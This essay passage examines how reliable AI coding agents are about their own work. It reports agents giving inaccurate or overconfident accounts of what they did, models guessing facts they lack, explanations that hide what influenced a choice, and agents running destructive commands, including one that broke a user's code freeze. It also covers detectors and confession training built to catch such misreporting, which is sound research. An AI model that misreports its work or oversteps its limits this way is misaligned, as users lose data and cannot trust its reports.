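The models were also poor at telling working code from broken code. Given one working attempt and one broken one, a reviewer would have rated the working one higher 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model; chance would give 50%. Estimates made before any code was written were slightly better for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one task, a model initially estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. After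 seeing tidy code that in fact failed, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%.

Telling reviewers to look for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of failed attempts that they rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally, so it didn't make the reviewer better at telling them apart.

Checking with a second model may add little independent judgment. When the three models predicted the outcome before the work began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

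A model may contain more information than its stated confidence conveys. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) examined three small open models working on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. Signals from inside the network predicted success better than measures based on the model's output did. These signals might only reflect how hard the task is, so the result doesn't show that a model knows it has failed and conceals it. But a developer with access to the network could perhaps use the signals to warn the user.

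### What the word "safe" is worth

An agent can describe almost every command correctly and still give the user very little help with the dangerous ones. Suppose that 2% of requests lead to a destructive command. The agent calls 98% of the harmless commands safe, but it also calls 80% of the destructive ones safe. The figures are invented, and for 10,000 commands they give these totals:

| | Agent calls it safe | Agent calls it dangerous | Total |
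|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,604 | 196 | 9,800 |
| Destructive | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 9,764 | 236 | 10,000 |

Before reading the agent's description, the user faces a 2% risk that a command is destructive. Of the 9,764 commands the agent calls safe, 160 (about 1.6%) are destructive. The agent describes 96% of all commands correctly, but a command it calls safe is only slightly less likely to be destructive than one picked at random.

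The agent calls destructive commands safe almost as readily as harmless ones. Its warnings are much more informative, because 40 of the 236 commands it calls dangerous, or about 17%, are destructive. A user should take them seriously, but one who stopped only at warnings would let 160 of the 200 destructive commands through.

An agent can be very accurate about harmless commands and still misjudge many destructive ones, because it would often have chosen a different command if it had recognised that one was destructive. The destructive commands that reach the user are therefore disproportionately the ones the agent has misunderstood, and the same false belief produces both the command and its description. This is apparently what happened with Alexey Grigorev's agent and `terraform destroy`. If the user asks such an agent whether it is sure, it may rely on the same belief again.

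The agent's description of a command becomes useful when the agent looks at the system first, for the same reason that a read-back check is useful afterwards. If the agent listed what each command would affect and, as a result, called only 10% of destructive commands safe, the risk that a command it called safe was destructive would fall from 2% to about 0.2%.

Overclaims are easier to catch because the agent's own records contradict them. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compared reports with session records and found 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same model found 60% when simply asked to look for them. Such a detector can't supply a fact that the record lacks, such as the location of Anuraag Gupta's files.

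### Guessing about facts

The Replit agent didn't have the relevant documentation when it wrongly claimed that a rollback couldn't restore the database. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess when they lack the information to answer. It asks factual questions on a wide range of topics and, among those a model doesn't answer correctly, counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it didn't know.

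The rate varies widely among leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate means about five wrong answers per hundred questions.

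Newer models don't always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the guessing rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, on an earlier version of the test. The rate then rose partway back with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon also guesses more than Argon, though it answers more questions correctly.

None of these tests involved agent work. A coding agent can often look up what it doesn't know, so a model that guesses freely in a quiz might guess less with the documentation at hand. It might also guess more, since many questions in a coding session concern the user's own system, which no model could have learned about in training. The figures do show that even one of the most capable models available can answer more than half the time when it should decline.

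### Asking a model why it did something

Research gives several reasons to doubt the explanations agents give when they confess to mistakes. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions arranged so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" on new questions and justified it with arguments that didn't mention the pattern that had influenced them.

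Kaddour and colleagues cite research by Lindsey that found "limited but functional introspective awareness" in language models, so models may have some access to their own workings. That access is much less than a model would need to reconstruct why it chose a particular command twenty minutes earlier.

Agents also overstate what they know about the causes of problems. Of the withdrawn claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 25 presented an unproven cause as established. In one session, a developer's audio player produced no sound. A subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio, and the main agent reported as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data". The rewritten player compiled, but that didn't show what had caused the silence.

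Some models admit to faults they may not have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to show, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four of these traits on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. The test used only 40 questions per trait, and some of the admissions may have been accurate, since language models do invent citations without special training. Still, the difference between models is large, and an admission from a model that confesses easily is weak evidence that it has the fault. Jason Lemkin's leading question to the Replit agent would have made it even easier for the agent to confess.

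OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess reliably. After answering, the model can produce a confession in which it lists the instructions that applied, judges whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainty. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the answer.

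In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its private reasoning that its counts might not be exact, but it labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" anyway. In the confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement. The method should catch this sort of false claim, because the model had the information it needed to correct it.

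Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it misbehaved in half the cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of its violations. If it misbehaved in a tenth, it failed to confess to 44%. OpenAI says the model was very likely to confess when it had misbehaved, which suggests the share was closer to 9%.

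In almost all the cases where the model failed to confess, it was sincerely mistaken, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its error. Training a model to report its beliefs honestly can't correct those beliefs. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and the tests didn't focus on agents running commands.

With a confession like this, Lemkin might have learned promptly that the agent had broken his code freeze, since the instruction and the command were both in the agent's record. The confession probably wouldn't have corrected the claim about rollback, because the agent apparently had no reason to doubt it.
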